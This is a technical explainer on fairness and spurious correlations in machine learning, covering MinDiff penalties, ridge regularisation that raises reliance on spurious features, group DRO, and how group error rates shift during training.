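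### A fairness penalty that switches off

A developer can also penalise the gap directly instead of changing the weights or the data. MinDiff, part of Google's TensorFlow toolkit for responsible AI, adds a penalty to the training loss equal to λ times a measure of how much the model's outputs differ between groups among people with the favourable outcome. It aims for equal opportunity, so on CelebA it compares the predicted probabilities of being blond for blond men and blond women.

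Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, found that MinDiff did little for large networks. On CelebA, networks with a width of about 11 or more could fit all the training data. At width 5, MinDiff with λ = 1.5 reduced the gap between groups in the share of blond people missed from 48.8 to 37.1 percentage points, while the overall error rose from 4.7% to 5.5%. At width 64, the gap went from 42.5 to 41.6 points, a change well within the margin of error.

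MinDiff stops working once the training loss reaches zero. The network then gives every blond person in the training data, man or woman, an almost 100% probability of being blond. The two sets of outputs are the same, so the penalty is zero and no longer affects training, even though a large gap remains on new photographs. Any penalty on differences in training error has this problem, but a penalty on the prediction gap does not, because a perfect fit reproduces the difference in base rates between the groups.

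Veldanda and colleagues therefore tried to keep the training loss above zero. They tested early stopping, smaller batches (fewer examples per training step), weight decay and *loss flooding*. Flooding replaces the loss L with |L − b| + b, so training raises the loss whenever it falls below b.

The table shows overall errors on CelebA when the share of blond people missed differs by at most 10 points between men and women. To meet this limit, the researchers chose a separate decision threshold for each group after training.

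| Training | Width 5 | Width 19 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No MinDiff | 5.92% | 6.51% | 5.76% |
| MinDiff (λ = 1.5) | 6.36% | 6.54% | 6.07% |
| MinDiff, weight decay 0.001 | 5.82% | 6.53% | 5.08% |
| MinDiff, weight decay 0.1 | 6.15% | 5.82% | 6.57% |
| MinDiff, early stopping | 6.37% | 5.63% | 4.70% |
| MinDiff, flooding at b = 0.05 | 6.28% | 6.30% | 5.49% |
| MinDiff, flooding at b = 0.1 | 6.30% | 5.25% | 4.67% |

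Flooding and early stopping were about equally good at width 64, since the difference between them was smaller than the uncertainty. The best strength of weight decay depended on network size. On Waterbirds, early stopping and weight decay clearly helped large models, but flooding helped only a little. Smaller batches helped on both datasets only when the model was just about large enough to fit the training data.

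The result also depended on which loss determined when to stop training. Stopping when the ordinary validation loss began to rise gave the 4.70% in the table, while using the total loss, which includes the MinDiff penalty, gave 6.80%, possibly because an untrained network makes nearly random predictions for everyone. The penalty therefore starts low and rises as the network learns, which could end training too soon.

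Early stopping alone might have produced these gains, but another comparison suggests that the MinDiff penalty contributed. With early stopping at width 64, raising λ from 0.5 to 1.5 lowered the error from 5.45% to 4.70%.

### Fairness overfitting

A model can also look fairer on its training data than on new data without fitting every label. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) define the fairness generalisation error as the expected gap on new data minus the gap on the training data. They trained neural networks on the COMPAS data, with and without penalties on the prediction gap. All the methods overfitted on fairness, especially with few examples, and some penalties led to twice as much of this overfitting as ordinary training.

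The researchers proved an upper limit on this error. The limit rises with the amount of information that the trained model retains about its training examples, and with the imbalance between the groups. The imbalance enters through

1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2),

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of examples in the two groups. With 1,000 examples, this is about 0.004 if the groups are equal in size and 0.011 if they divide 900 to 100. As in the two-average model, most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group.

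This result led Laakom and colleagues to draw half of every training batch from each group. With 2,500 training examples and gender as the group, the prediction gap on new data fell from 0.026 to 0.003 for one penalty and from 0.098 to 0.008 for another, but only from 0.136 to 0.126 for a third. These figures do not prove that balancing works by reducing overfitting, because they do not compare the gap on new data with the gap on training data. Balanced batches may instead make the penalty's estimate of the gap more accurate at each step.

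### Which training choices matter

The choice of optimiser can matter more than a specialised fairness method. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared training choices and fairness methods on seven image datasets, using more than 10,000 hours of GPU time. The optimiser, its learning rate and the pre-trained weights clearly affected accuracy and disparity. Batch size, weight decay and network depth had weaker or less consistent effects. Many fairness methods did not reliably beat ordinary training with well-chosen settings.

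Tan and colleagues found that weight decay had a weak effect in ordinary training. This does not contradict Veldanda and colleagues, who combined weight decay with a penalty on the gap that works only when the training loss is not zero. Sagawa and colleagues' results fit the same explanation, since strong regularisation helped the worst group only when the training objective gave that group extra weight.

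Tan and colleagues recommend data augmentation, which trains the model on randomly altered copies of the images. One method, RandAugment, improved overall performance on all seven datasets, and the worse-off group did at least about as well as before. But the performance gap between groups widened slightly on five of the seven, because the better-off group often gained more. Augmentation can therefore help both groups, but it does not reliably make them more equal.

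Larger models can also be more evenly accurate across classes. In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026) trained small networks on CIFAR-100, a set of images with 100 equally common classes. As one type of network grew from 22,000 to 4.7 million parameters, its overall accuracy rose from 42% to 75%. Accuracy on the five hardest classes rose from 10% to 53%, and on the five easiest from 78% to 94%.

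This is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues' simulations, in which increasing model size helped the worst group when the groups were balanced. Alnemari and colleagues warn that very small models lose accuracy on rare classes first, but their experiment shows this only for hard classes, because CIFAR-100 has no rare classes.

As the networks grew, the set of images they misclassified also changed. Of the test images that either the smallest or the largest network misclassified, both misclassified 35%. The overlap would have been 42% if the largest network had made only errors that the smallest also made. A developer who tests a large network and then deploys a small one therefore can't assume that its errors will affect the same people.

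### Recent worst-group results

Current models do better on Waterbirds, though direct comparison is difficult because researchers define the groups differently. Tan and colleagues used only two groups, defined by the background. Their model had an error of 15.8% in the worse group after ordinary training, and retraining the last layer on balanced groups reduced this to 10.9%. Qwen2.5-VL 72B, a general model for images and text, had an error of 8.7% without training on the dataset.

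Comparing errors between backgrounds hides much of the problem if both kinds of bird are combined. A model that relies on the background misclassifies waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so the error totals for the two backgrounds can be similar. These errors are visible in Sagawa and colleagues' four groups, which separate birds by both kind and background. Tan and colleagues also compared error rates between backgrounds for each kind of bird, and this measure was much worse for ordinary training than for last-layer retraining.

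Success on Waterbirds also may not carry over to disparities between groups of people. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) and Tan and colleagues both found that many methods clearly beat ordinary training on Waterbirds, but Tan and colleagues had more difficulty achieving similar gains on datasets of people. On CelebA, where they used wavy hair as the label, ordinary training had a worst-group error of 16.2%, while Qwen2.5-VL 72B had 34.0% despite its good result on birds. In tests of four families of image-and-text models, larger versions were usually more accurate, but the average gap between groups sometimes widened.

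Error rates can be higher in more narrowly defined groups. In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify gender from photographs of faces and measured errors for combinations of personal characteristics and conditions such as lighting and image quality. On the UTKFace dataset, a ResNet-50 network had an overall error of 7.7% but a worst-group error of 34.1%. On CelebA, the figures were 1.1% and 8.6%.

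Giving small groups more weight reduced the worst-group error to 25.8% on UTKFace and 7.6% on CelebA, without increasing the overall error. Reweighting can therefore still help a large network in practice. Aslam and colleagues started from a pre-trained network and made only ten passes through the data, far short of the limit at which weights stop mattering. But they used a single random seed, so some of the smaller differences between methods could be due to chance. No method was best on every dataset and network.

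Label noise makes it harder to find the examples that deserve more weight. Many methods have no group labels for the training data, so they look for examples with a high loss and assume these belong to a neglected minority, but mislabelled examples also have a high loss. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead give more weight to examples that resemble a small, correctly labelled reference set in which minority groups are well represented. They compare examples only within the same recorded class, so a landbird mislabelled as a waterbird tends to look unlike the reference waterbirds and receives little weight.

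They report better worst-group accuracy than earlier methods, even when the wrong labels are concentrated in minority groups. However, their formula never reduces an example's weight to exactly zero. In the linear model of Sagawa and colleagues, such weights would stop mattering if training continued for long enough, and a classifier that fits every label would also memorise the wrong ones.

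## Coloured digits: the penalty that minimises error and increases reliance on colour

A strong penalty reduced large networks' errors on their worst group when training gave that group extra weight. In ordinary training, a penalty can have the opposite effect. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, show that a ridge penalty can make a linear regression rely on a spurious feature that it would ignore, on average, without the penalty. They also prove that, under certain conditions, this reliance is still rising with the penalty at the value that gives the lowest test loss.

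One of their datasets, Color-MNIST, contains handwritten zeros and ones. Most zeros are blue and most ones are red, so colour helps to predict the digit. In the similar dataset that Subramonian and colleagues used to compare shared and separate models, colour was random.

### Measuring reliance on colour

Let x be the core inputs (the digit's shape), v the spurious inputs (its colour) and y the outcome, which depends only on x and noise. For a predictor f, the reliance measure is

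C = Cov(f(x̃, v), y)

where x̃ is the shape from a different, randomly chosen image. The predictor therefore sees one image's colour with another image's shape, and C measures whether its output still varies with the first image's label. Only the colour could cause this, so C is zero if the predictor ignores colour. (This C is unrelated to the Chernoff information.)

A high C guarantees errors when colour no longer matches shape. If the predictions and the true outcomes both have mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error on the recombined images is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²). For C = 0.6, the minimum is 0.4.

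### Why ridge uses colour and least squares does not

With more examples than inputs and no penalty, the least-squares coefficients equal the true ones plus an error that comes only from label noise. The true coefficient on colour is zero and the error averages to zero, so the expected C is zero even if colour and shape are strongly correlated.

In a single training set, noise still gives colour some weight, positive or negative. If there is one shape input and one colour input, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, then with 100 examples and a noise variance of 1 the colour coefficient has a standard deviation of about 0.17. Positive and negative values cancel in the average of C. For models trained on people's preferences, *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses the mean square of the spurious features' contribution, in which they would not cancel.

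Ridge gives colour a positive weight on average. Suppose the shape x and the colour v are each 1 or −1, their correlation α is 0.8, and y = x. Colour then agrees with shape in 90% of images. Coefficients of (1, 0) on shape and colour always predict y correctly and have a squared size of 1. Coefficients of (0.5, 0.5) give the same predictions whenever colour agrees with shape, and have a squared size of 0.5. If the penalty is 0.5 times the squared size, the mean squared error plus the penalty is 0.5 for the first pair and 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 for the second.

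The best coefficients are

shape: (1 + τ − α²)/((1 + τ)² − α²)

colour: ατ/((1 + τ)² − α²)

where τ is the effective penalty. This equals λ when data are unlimited and is larger when they are limited. For α = 0.8 and τ = 0.5, the coefficients are 0.534 and 0.248, and C is 0.8 × 0.248 ≈ 0.20. The prediction for a 1 is 0.78 if the colour agrees and 0.29 if it conflicts, so the squared errors are about 0.05 and 0.51. With no penalty and no noise, both errors are zero.

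The ridge penalty increases reliance on colour because shape and colour usually vary together. Their sum therefore has much more variance than their difference, and ridge shrinks coefficients most along low-variance directions. Here it keeps 78% of the coefficient along the sum and 29% along the difference, the direction that distinguishes shape from colour.

A classifier that used only the sign of the prediction would still classify every image in this example correctly. But the penalty has moved the conflicting images closer to the boundary, so it takes less noise to push them across.

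Noise in the inputs acts like a ridge penalty, so if both inputs had independent noise with variance 0.5, least squares without a penalty would produce the same two coefficients. The zero-reliance result therefore depends on accurate measurements of the core inputs and on a linear relationship.

### What makes a spurious feature simple

Spurious features are often called "simple", and Bombari and Mondelli link this simplicity to how the features' variation is distributed. The pixels of a plain blue background tend to change together from one image to the next, so most of their variance lies in a few directions. The researchers measure simplicity by the largest variance in any direction, and the dependence between spurious and core features by how much the spurious inputs still vary once the core inputs are known. In the example, this remaining variance is 1 − α² = 0.36.

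Their upper limit on C can rise with the first quantity and fall with the second. The limit is loose, since in the example it is 0.8, four times the actual value. But changing the scale of the colour input shows the same pattern directly. With the correlation still at 0.8 and τ at 0.5, C is 0.08 when the variance of colour is 0.25, 0.20 when it is 1, and 0.31 when it is 4. The penalty depends on the coefficient, and an input that varies widely can have a large effect with only a small coefficient. At a variance of 16, colour affects the prediction slightly more than shape does, and the classifier gets the conflicting images wrong.

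### The penalty with the lowest test loss

As the penalty grows from zero, C rises to a peak and then falls. In the example with equal variances, the peak is at τ = √(1 − α²) = 0.6. A very large penalty brings C close to zero, but only because it shrinks all predictions. The colour coefficient keeps growing relative to the shape coefficient, from 46% of it at τ = 0.5 towards 80%.

Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with noisy labels and more examples than inputs, the test loss at first falls as λ increases and eventually rises. (The test data have the same correlation between colour and shape as the training data.) If the core inputs are also uncorrelated with one another and have equal variances, C rises at least until λ reaches some value λ_C. The penalty with the lowest test loss is no greater than λ_C if

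p/n ≤ (s_min/4) × min(1, (2s_max/σ²)/(s_max/s_min + 1)²)

where p is the total number of inputs, n the number of examples, σ² the noise variance, and s_max and s_min the largest and smallest variances of the inputs in any direction.

This condition is strict. In the example, s_max is 1.8 and s_min is 0.2, so a noise variance of 0.25 would require about 139 examples per input. The researchers note that standard image datasets have many more examples than inputs. But they also note that pixels hardly vary in some directions, so s_min is close to zero and the condition is unlikely to hold. The evidence for the conflict in photographs and digits therefore comes from experiments.

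### How label noise enters

At a fixed λ, the formula that approximates C in large problems does not contain the noise variance. Noise affects reliance by changing which penalty is best. The paper does not prove that the best penalty rises with noise, but this follows from its approximation for the test loss,

L = (σ² + B)/(1 − T).

B is the squared error due to shrinkage. T, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how closely the model can fit the noise in its training data, and it falls as the penalty grows. Raising σ² by 1 adds 1/(1 − T) to the loss. This increase is largest where the penalty is weakest, so more noise can never lower the best penalty.

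Suppose there are 100 pairs of inputs like the one above and 1,000 examples. Ali and colleagues' formula for the best penalty applies here because the true signal is equally strong along the high-variance and low-variance directions. It gives λ = 0.2σ². The table shows the results, where test losses exclude the noise in new outcomes.

| Noise variance | Excess loss, no penalty | Best λ | Excess loss at best λ | C at best λ |
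|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.05 | 0.052 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.20 | 0.156 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.80 | 0.376 | 0.19 |

With clean labels, the most accurate predictor ignores colour. With a noise variance of 1, the best penalty removes more than a third of the excess loss but raises C from an average of zero to 0.17. The best penalty stays weaker than the one at which C peaks until the noise variance reaches about 2.7. This experiment has only five examples per input, so the conflict can occur well outside the range that the theorem covers. In the last row, the best penalty is stronger than the one at which C peaks, and a slightly stronger penalty would reduce C.

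### Large models behave as if they had a penalty

Neural networks can rely on spurious features even when training includes no penalty. Bombari and Mondelli explain this with a random-features model, which applies a non-linear function to a random projection of the inputs. They prove that if the number of features m grows fast enough relative to the number of examples, the model's prediction for a new case approaches that of a linear ridge regression with penalty

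λ̃ = (p/n) × (b/a) + (p/m) × (λ/a).

Here a is the strength of the non-linear function's linear part, and b is the strength of the rest. The first term remains when λ is zero.

This term arises because the non-linear part gives each training example an almost unique pattern. The model can use that pattern to memorise the example, as it can with the noise inputs in Sagawa and colleagues' analysis. In the equations for the coefficients, the patterns add a constant to the diagonal of a matrix, exactly as a ridge penalty does. The linear projections that Subramonian and colleagues studied have no non-linear part, so b is zero and the term disappears.

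The effective penalty depends on the non-linear function. With 800 inputs, 2,000 examples and no explicit penalty, it is about 0.05 for tanh, a common choice, and about 0.005 for a function closer to linear. In simulations, C was clearly positive for tanh and close to zero for the other function. Adding examples shrinks the first term, but adding features does not remove it.

### Experiments with digits and photographs

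In simulations with 400 core and 400 spurious inputs, C was near zero when the penalty λ was small, peaked when λ was about 1 and then fell. When λ was around 0.1, C was rising while the test loss was still falling. Increasing the largest variance of the spurious inputs raised C, and making these inputs more independent of the core inputs lowered it.

The main Color-MNIST experiments used 1,000 or 2,000 training images, in which colour matched the digit about 93% of the time. The curves for linear regression had the same shape as in the simulations, with C rising until λ reached about 10. When the researchers strengthened the correlation between colour and digit, C rose and the test loss fell. Using colour helps as long as the test images have the same correlation.

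For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the task was to tell boats from trucks. The researchers treated the middle 22 × 22 pixels as the core feature and the surrounding pixels as the spurious one, and measured C by pairing the centres with different backgrounds. They then added random noise to the backgrounds to spread their variance over more directions, and C fell. The fall matches the prediction about simplicity, but the noise also hid information about the background, which could lower C too.

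Small neural networks with two layers of weights produced similar curves at high penalties. Unlike linear regression, they still relied on the spurious feature when λ was close to zero, on both Color-MNIST and CIFAR-10. An effective penalty could explain this, but these networks also learn their own features, which the theory does not cover. In another test, the researchers linked boats and trucks to different image distortions, with a correlation of 0.95. As λ increased, the network's C rose slightly and then fell.

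### Spurious features that ridge suppresses

The conflict arises only if the spurious feature really is correlated with the outcome in the population. A penalty reduces reliance on features that look predictive only because of chance patterns in the training sample. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) studies such features in linear probes, which are regressions that read information from a network's internal activity. Suppose a direction has a standard deviation of 0.01 and no true relationship with a target whose standard deviation is 1. With 10,000 examples, least squares typically gives the direction a coefficient with a magnitude of around 1. Ridge with λ = 0.01 reduces this to around 0.01.

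Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, also considered spurious features unrelated to the task. They found that models memorise these features less as they generalise better, so reliance on them falls as accuracy improves.

Whitening rescales the inputs so that they vary equally in every direction, which lets a developer keep a penalty without favouring colour. If a developer whitened shape and colour together in the two-input example, ridge would shrink the shape coefficient and leave the colour coefficient at zero. This may help to explain the result stated in the title of *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026).

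### Why penalties helped the reweighted networks

A penalty limits how closely a model can fit its training data, so the model has to make some errors, and the training objective determines which examples it gets wrong. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, compared ordinary training with group DRO, which minimises the highest average training loss of any group. They trained ResNet50 networks on the Waterbirds and CelebA photographs, with the usual penalty of 0.0001 and a much stronger one (1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA). The table gives test errors.

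| Dataset and objective | Average error, usual penalty | Average error, strong penalty | Worst-group error, usual penalty | Worst-group error, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary | 2.7% | 4.3% | 40.0% | 78.7% |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 2.6% | 3.4% | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| CelebA, ordinary | 5.2% | 4.2% | 58.9% | 62.2% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 5.3% | 6.5% | 58.9% | 13.3% |

With ordinary training on CelebA, the strong penalty lowered the average error but raised the worst-group error, which is the conflict that Bombari and Mondelli describe. On Waterbirds, it raised both errors. Under group DRO, the same penalties reduced the worst-group error on both datasets.

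With the usual penalty, the networks fitted almost every training image under either objective, so the choice of objective made little difference on CelebA. With the strong penalty, they no longer could, and ordinary training misclassified 64% of the worst group's training images on Waterbirds and 60% on CelebA, compared with 2.5% and 6.6% under group DRO.

In the two-input example, reliance on colour depends on the training objective. If training gives equal total weight to images whose colour agrees and images whose colour conflicts, colour and shape are uncorrelated in the weighted data. Ridge with τ = 0.5 then gives shape a coefficient of 0.667 and colour a coefficient of zero. The squared error on conflicting images falls from 0.51 to 0.11, the same as on agreeing images, while the overall error rises from 0.094 to 0.111.

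Discarding majority examples also removes the correlation, and the strength of the penalty then matters much less. In their later study of model size, Sagawa and colleagues varied the penalty from 10⁻⁹ to 100 for large random-features models on Waterbirds and simulated data. Models trained on balanced subsamples had reasonably low worst-group errors at most penalty strengths, but reweighted models did only when the penalty was strong enough to stop them from fitting the training data perfectly.

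The unpenalised models also differ. In linear regression with accurate inputs and enough examples, the unpenalised fit does not rely on colour on average, so a penalty can only add reliance. A large network without a penalty already relies on the spurious feature and memorises the exceptions, so a penalty combined with group weights can improve it, though not always. When Sagawa and colleagues strengthened the penalty on BERT, a language model, in a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the worst-group accuracy stayed about the same or fell.

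## Which group is learned first, and when to stop training

Stopping training early acts much like a ridge penalty, so it can also change which group has the higher error. A model may learn one group's pattern before the other's, and the group with the higher error can change during training, sometimes more than once. Longer training may narrow the gap in error between the groups for a while and later widen it.

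### A solvable model of training over time

In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) worked out how two groups' errors change while a linear model trains. Their data form two clusters, one for each group, with centres on opposite sides of the origin. Each group has its own share of the data, its own variance, and its own linear rule that labels each person 1 or −1. The model trains by stochastic gradient descent, taking one step per example. No example appears twice, so the model cannot memorise its training data.

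With many inputs, a few summary quantities determine both groups' errors. M measures how far the model's coefficients point along the line between the two centres. R_A and R_B measure how well they align with each group's labelling rule, and Q is their squared length (all suitably scaled). The expected squared error in group A is

1 + M² + V_A·Q − 2α_A·M − 2β_A·R_A

where V_A is the variance of A's inputs and α_A is the share of A's labels that are 1 minus the share that are −1. The constant β_A is about 0.8 times the standard deviation of A's inputs if its labels are nearly balanced. The formula for B is the same, except that the sign of the α·M term changes because B's centre lies on the other side.

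The researchers proved that these quantities follow smooth curves as the number of inputs grows. If one unit of time means as many examples as there are inputs, the main timescales are

1/(η(v + V̄)) for M

1/(ηV̄) for R_A and R_B

where η sets the step size, v is the squared distance of the centres from the origin, and V̄ is the average variance across the population. Q also depends on a third timescale, which is about half the second when steps are small. The model therefore learns where the clusters lie before it learns the labelling rules, and the difference is large when the centres are far apart.

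### Three phases and two crossings

In one of the paper's examples, A makes up 75% of the data. The variance is 0.1 in A and 0.5 in B, and the label is 1 for about 67% of A and 56% of B. The centres are so far apart (v = 100) that M settles about 500 times faster than R_A and R_B. The table shows what the formulas give for this example, assuming very small steps. It also includes misclassification rates, which are not part of the paper's calculation. Time is in units of 1/(ηV̄).

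| Training time | Squared error, A | Squared error, B | Overall squared error | Misclassified in A | Misclassified in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 1.09 | 0.94 | 33% | 56% |
| 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 26% | 31% |
| 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 16% | 22% |
| 1.31 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 8% | 18% |
| Unlimited | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 6% | 15% |

At first, the model relies on the spurious difference between the clusters and predicts 1 for everyone in A and −1 for everyone in B. These predictions are right for most of A but wrong for most of B, because A is larger and its labels are more one-sided.

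In the second phase, B's error falls faster because its inputs vary more. The same coefficients produce larger predictions for B, so even small coefficients bring many of its predictions close to 1 or −1.

The coefficients then keep growing, because A needs larger ones. They become too large for B, whose squared error rises from 0.52 to 0.62. With small steps, the group with the larger product of share and standard deviation ends up with the lower error. This product is 0.24 for A and 0.18 for B.

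The two groups' squared errors are equal at two times during training, so equality alone is a poor reason to stop. At the first crossing, both errors are still 0.71. By the second, both have fallen to 0.52. Training further lowers the overall error by only 0.03 but creates a gap of 0.17 between the groups. If the two centres coincide, the first phase disappears and the errors cross at most once.

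However, the misclassification rate is higher in B at every time in the table. The crossings in this example are therefore in the size of the errors, and a developer who uses only the predicted labels would never see B do better. In simulations with a small neural network and different settings, Jain and colleagues did find two crossings in both the loss and the misclassification rate.

The final order also depends on regularisation and step size. With weight decay added to the network, the higher-variance group ended up ahead because it does better with small coefficients. Larger steps have the opposite effect in the linear model because they add noise to the coefficients, which causes more error where inputs vary more.

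### Crossings in image data

Jain and colleagues looked for the same phases in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Digits 0–4 formed one group and 5–9 the other, and they trained a two-layer network to detect rotated digits. One group made up 10% of the data, but they scaled its pixel values to give it five times the other group's standard deviation. The network learned this smaller group first, and the larger group later overtook it. When they also rotated 30% of one group and 70% of the other, a second crossing appeared.

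In CIFAR-10 photographs, average brightness took the place of variance. Darker groups needed a larger share of the data to end with the same loss as brighter ones. When the darker group made up 80% of the data, the brighter group had the lower loss at first, but the darker group had the lower loss by the end. The groups' shares had almost no effect until late in training.

The third check used CelebA and a pre-trained ResNet-18, and trained only an added final layer. The two groups' test accuracies crossed for three pairs of attributes, including one where the network had to detect glasses on people with and without bags under their eyes. They did not cross for several other pairs, so a developer cannot assume that they will.

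### Majority-only solutions

The minority's share mattered only late in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Bachoc and colleagues offer an explanation that also covers nonlinear models. They write the training loss as L = L₁ + L₀, where L₁ is the majority's contribution and L₀ is the minority's. When the minority is small, L₀ and its gradient are usually small too. Over most of the parameter space, a step that reduces L therefore also reduces L₁, and the model trains almost as if the minority were absent.

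At a majority-only solution, the gradient of L₁ is zero, so only the small gradient of L₀ remains. Suppose the gradient and curvature of L₀ never exceed τ, and the curvature of L₁ is at least δ in every direction near its solutions. If τ is small enough, each majority-only solution corresponds to exactly one solution of the full problem, which is at most 4τ/δ away.

The paper's simplest example has one parameter, x. The majority loss is x²/2, and the minority loss can be 0.03(x − 1)²/2. The best value of x is 0 for the majority, 1 for the minority and 0.029 for both together. The gradient of the total loss has magnitude 2.09 at x = −2 but only 0.03 at x = 0, the majority's best value, so a developer could easily conclude there that training has finished.

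The researchers measured how long the last part of training takes using ResNet-18 and CIFAR images, about 3% of which belonged to the minority group. They first trained the network on the majority alone, then continued from that solution with all the data. Over 30 runs, the network needed an average of 469 more epochs (passes through the data) to settle at the full-data solution, even though the two solutions' parameters differ by only 0.6%.

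This starting point was deliberately bad. From a random start, the minority's training accuracy reached 99% after about 140 epochs, compared with 600 from an unlucky start. Overall accuracy from the random start reached 99% after 100 epochs, so a developer who watched only that figure would have stopped about 40 epochs too soon.

### How long the minority takes to catch up

Bachoc and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the extra training. Reducing the remaining distance to a fraction ε of its original size takes a time of at least

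(1/Λ) log(1/ε)

where Λ is the largest curvature of the total loss. In the one-parameter example, with a step size of 0.01, removing 99% of the distance takes about 445 steps.

The bound does not depend on the minority's share, so it cannot explain why smaller minorities take longer to catch up. In this example, the extra training lowers the minority's loss by only 6%, because one parameter has to fit both groups.

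A better explanation may come from adding a second parameter, absent from the paper's example, that affects only the minority. Its curvature comes from the minority loss alone, so it is only 0.03. Removing 99% of the distance now takes about 15,300 steps, and this number is inversely proportional to the minority's weight. Longer training here helps the minority without hurting the majority. The theorem does not cover this case because it requires the majority loss to curve in every direction.

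Experiments confirm that smaller minorities take longer to learn. When one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes was cut to 30%, 10% or 1% of its images, ResNet-18 needed 113%, 164% or 292% more training to reach 90% accuracy on that class than to reach 90% overall. The delays were shorter for ResNet-101, a much larger network, at 64%, 90% and 145%. In the census income data, the delay was 416% for high-earning women, who made up 3% of the training set.

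Most of these delays are in training accuracy, so they measure how long a network takes to fit the minority's examples. The network may do this by memorising them, as Sagawa and colleagues' large networks did with the blond men in CelebA.

### A shortcut learned before the core feature

A network may also have to learn a different feature before it can classify the minority correctly. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), image networks at first had very low accuracy on images whose class did not match their group's usual class. Group membership was easier to recognise than class, so relying on it reduced the loss fastest. Swapping the roles of class and group weakened the bias early in training.

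*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for this order in a linearised neural network. The network learns the spurious feature faster at first if

(spurious strength) × (2a − 1) > core strength

where a is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. If they agree 95% of the time, the spurious feature needs to be at least 1.11 times as strong as the core feature.

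LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a result for a fully nonlinear network with d inputs, each 1 or −1. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two inputs, so it is 1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. Neither of these inputs predicts the label alone, so the network has to learn how they combine. The third input is a shortcut that equals the label for everyone except a minority with share q.

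The network has one hidden layer and trains on new examples at every step. In a very short first phase, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the sign that helps predict the majority's labels. This weight then grows exponentially. The core feature's weights also grow, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d. Soon the network's predictions depend almost entirely on the shortcut.

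In the final phase, the network classifies the majority so confidently that those examples contribute little to the gradient. The shortcut's growth slows, but the core feature stays suppressed. The network would learn XOR in this training time if there were no shortcut, but with the shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% in the majority and 0% in the minority as d increases.

The proof requires the minority's share, q, to shrink towards zero faster than 1/log d. When q is constant, the network can learn the core feature later, because the minority's large errors eventually stop the shortcut from growing and give the network time to learn the core feature. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough minority, several neurons began to learn the core feature at around step 500, and the network could eventually classify both groups correctly.

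For constant q, LaBonte and Muthukumar have a proof only for an idealised network with one neuron. The core feature overtakes the shortcut after a time of about

log(√g/w₀)/(2q(1 − q)g), with g = log((1 − q)/q)

where w₀ is the core feature's initial weight. If w₀ is 0.01, this time is about 13 when the minority makes up 10% of the data, 59 at 1% and 404 at 0.1%. Discarding majority examples raises q, so it should also bring the crossing forward.

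The network retained the shortcut after learning the core feature. In the simulations, some neurons specialised in one feature and some in the other. By contrast, in one example from Jain and colleagues, a linear model first aligned with a spurious feature that gave the right label 90% of the time, but finally aligned almost perfectly with the true rule.

The optimiser matters too. In simulations in *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), stochastic gradient descent kept the spurious feature after learning some of the core feature, whereas Adam learned the spurious feature early and then quickly replaced it.

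### When longer training helps and when it fits noise

Whether extra training helps the worst group depends on what the model still has to learn. In their work on group DRO, which minimises the highest group loss, Sagawa and colleagues compared networks trained for a few epochs with networks trained until they fitted the data. The table gives the test errors. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

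| Dataset and objective | Worst-group error, stopped early | Worst-group error, fully trained | Average error, stopped early | Average error, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary | 93.3% | 40.0% | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 14.0% | 23.1% | 6.8% | 2.6% |
| CelebA, ordinary | 75.0% | 58.9% | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 11.7% | 58.9% | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| MultiNLI, ordinary | 34.0% | 34.3% | 17.2% | 17.5% |
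| MultiNLI, group DRO | 22.3% | 33.6% | 18.6% | 18.0% |

Under ordinary training on photographs, networks stopped early had hardly begun to learn the worst group, so training for longer reduced the error on that group. Under group DRO, networks stopped early already classified most of the worst group correctly, and with further training they mainly memorised the remaining examples.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found a similar reversal when they balanced the classes but not the groups, either by sampling the rarer class more often or by giving it more weight. On CelebA and a set of toxic and non-toxic online comments, worst-group accuracy collapsed as training continued, and the benefit of balancing disappeared. They attribute this to overfitting on the few minority examples in the rarer class, which are repeated or heavily weighted during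 training. Well-tuned early stopping appeared to prevent most of the drop in accuracy.

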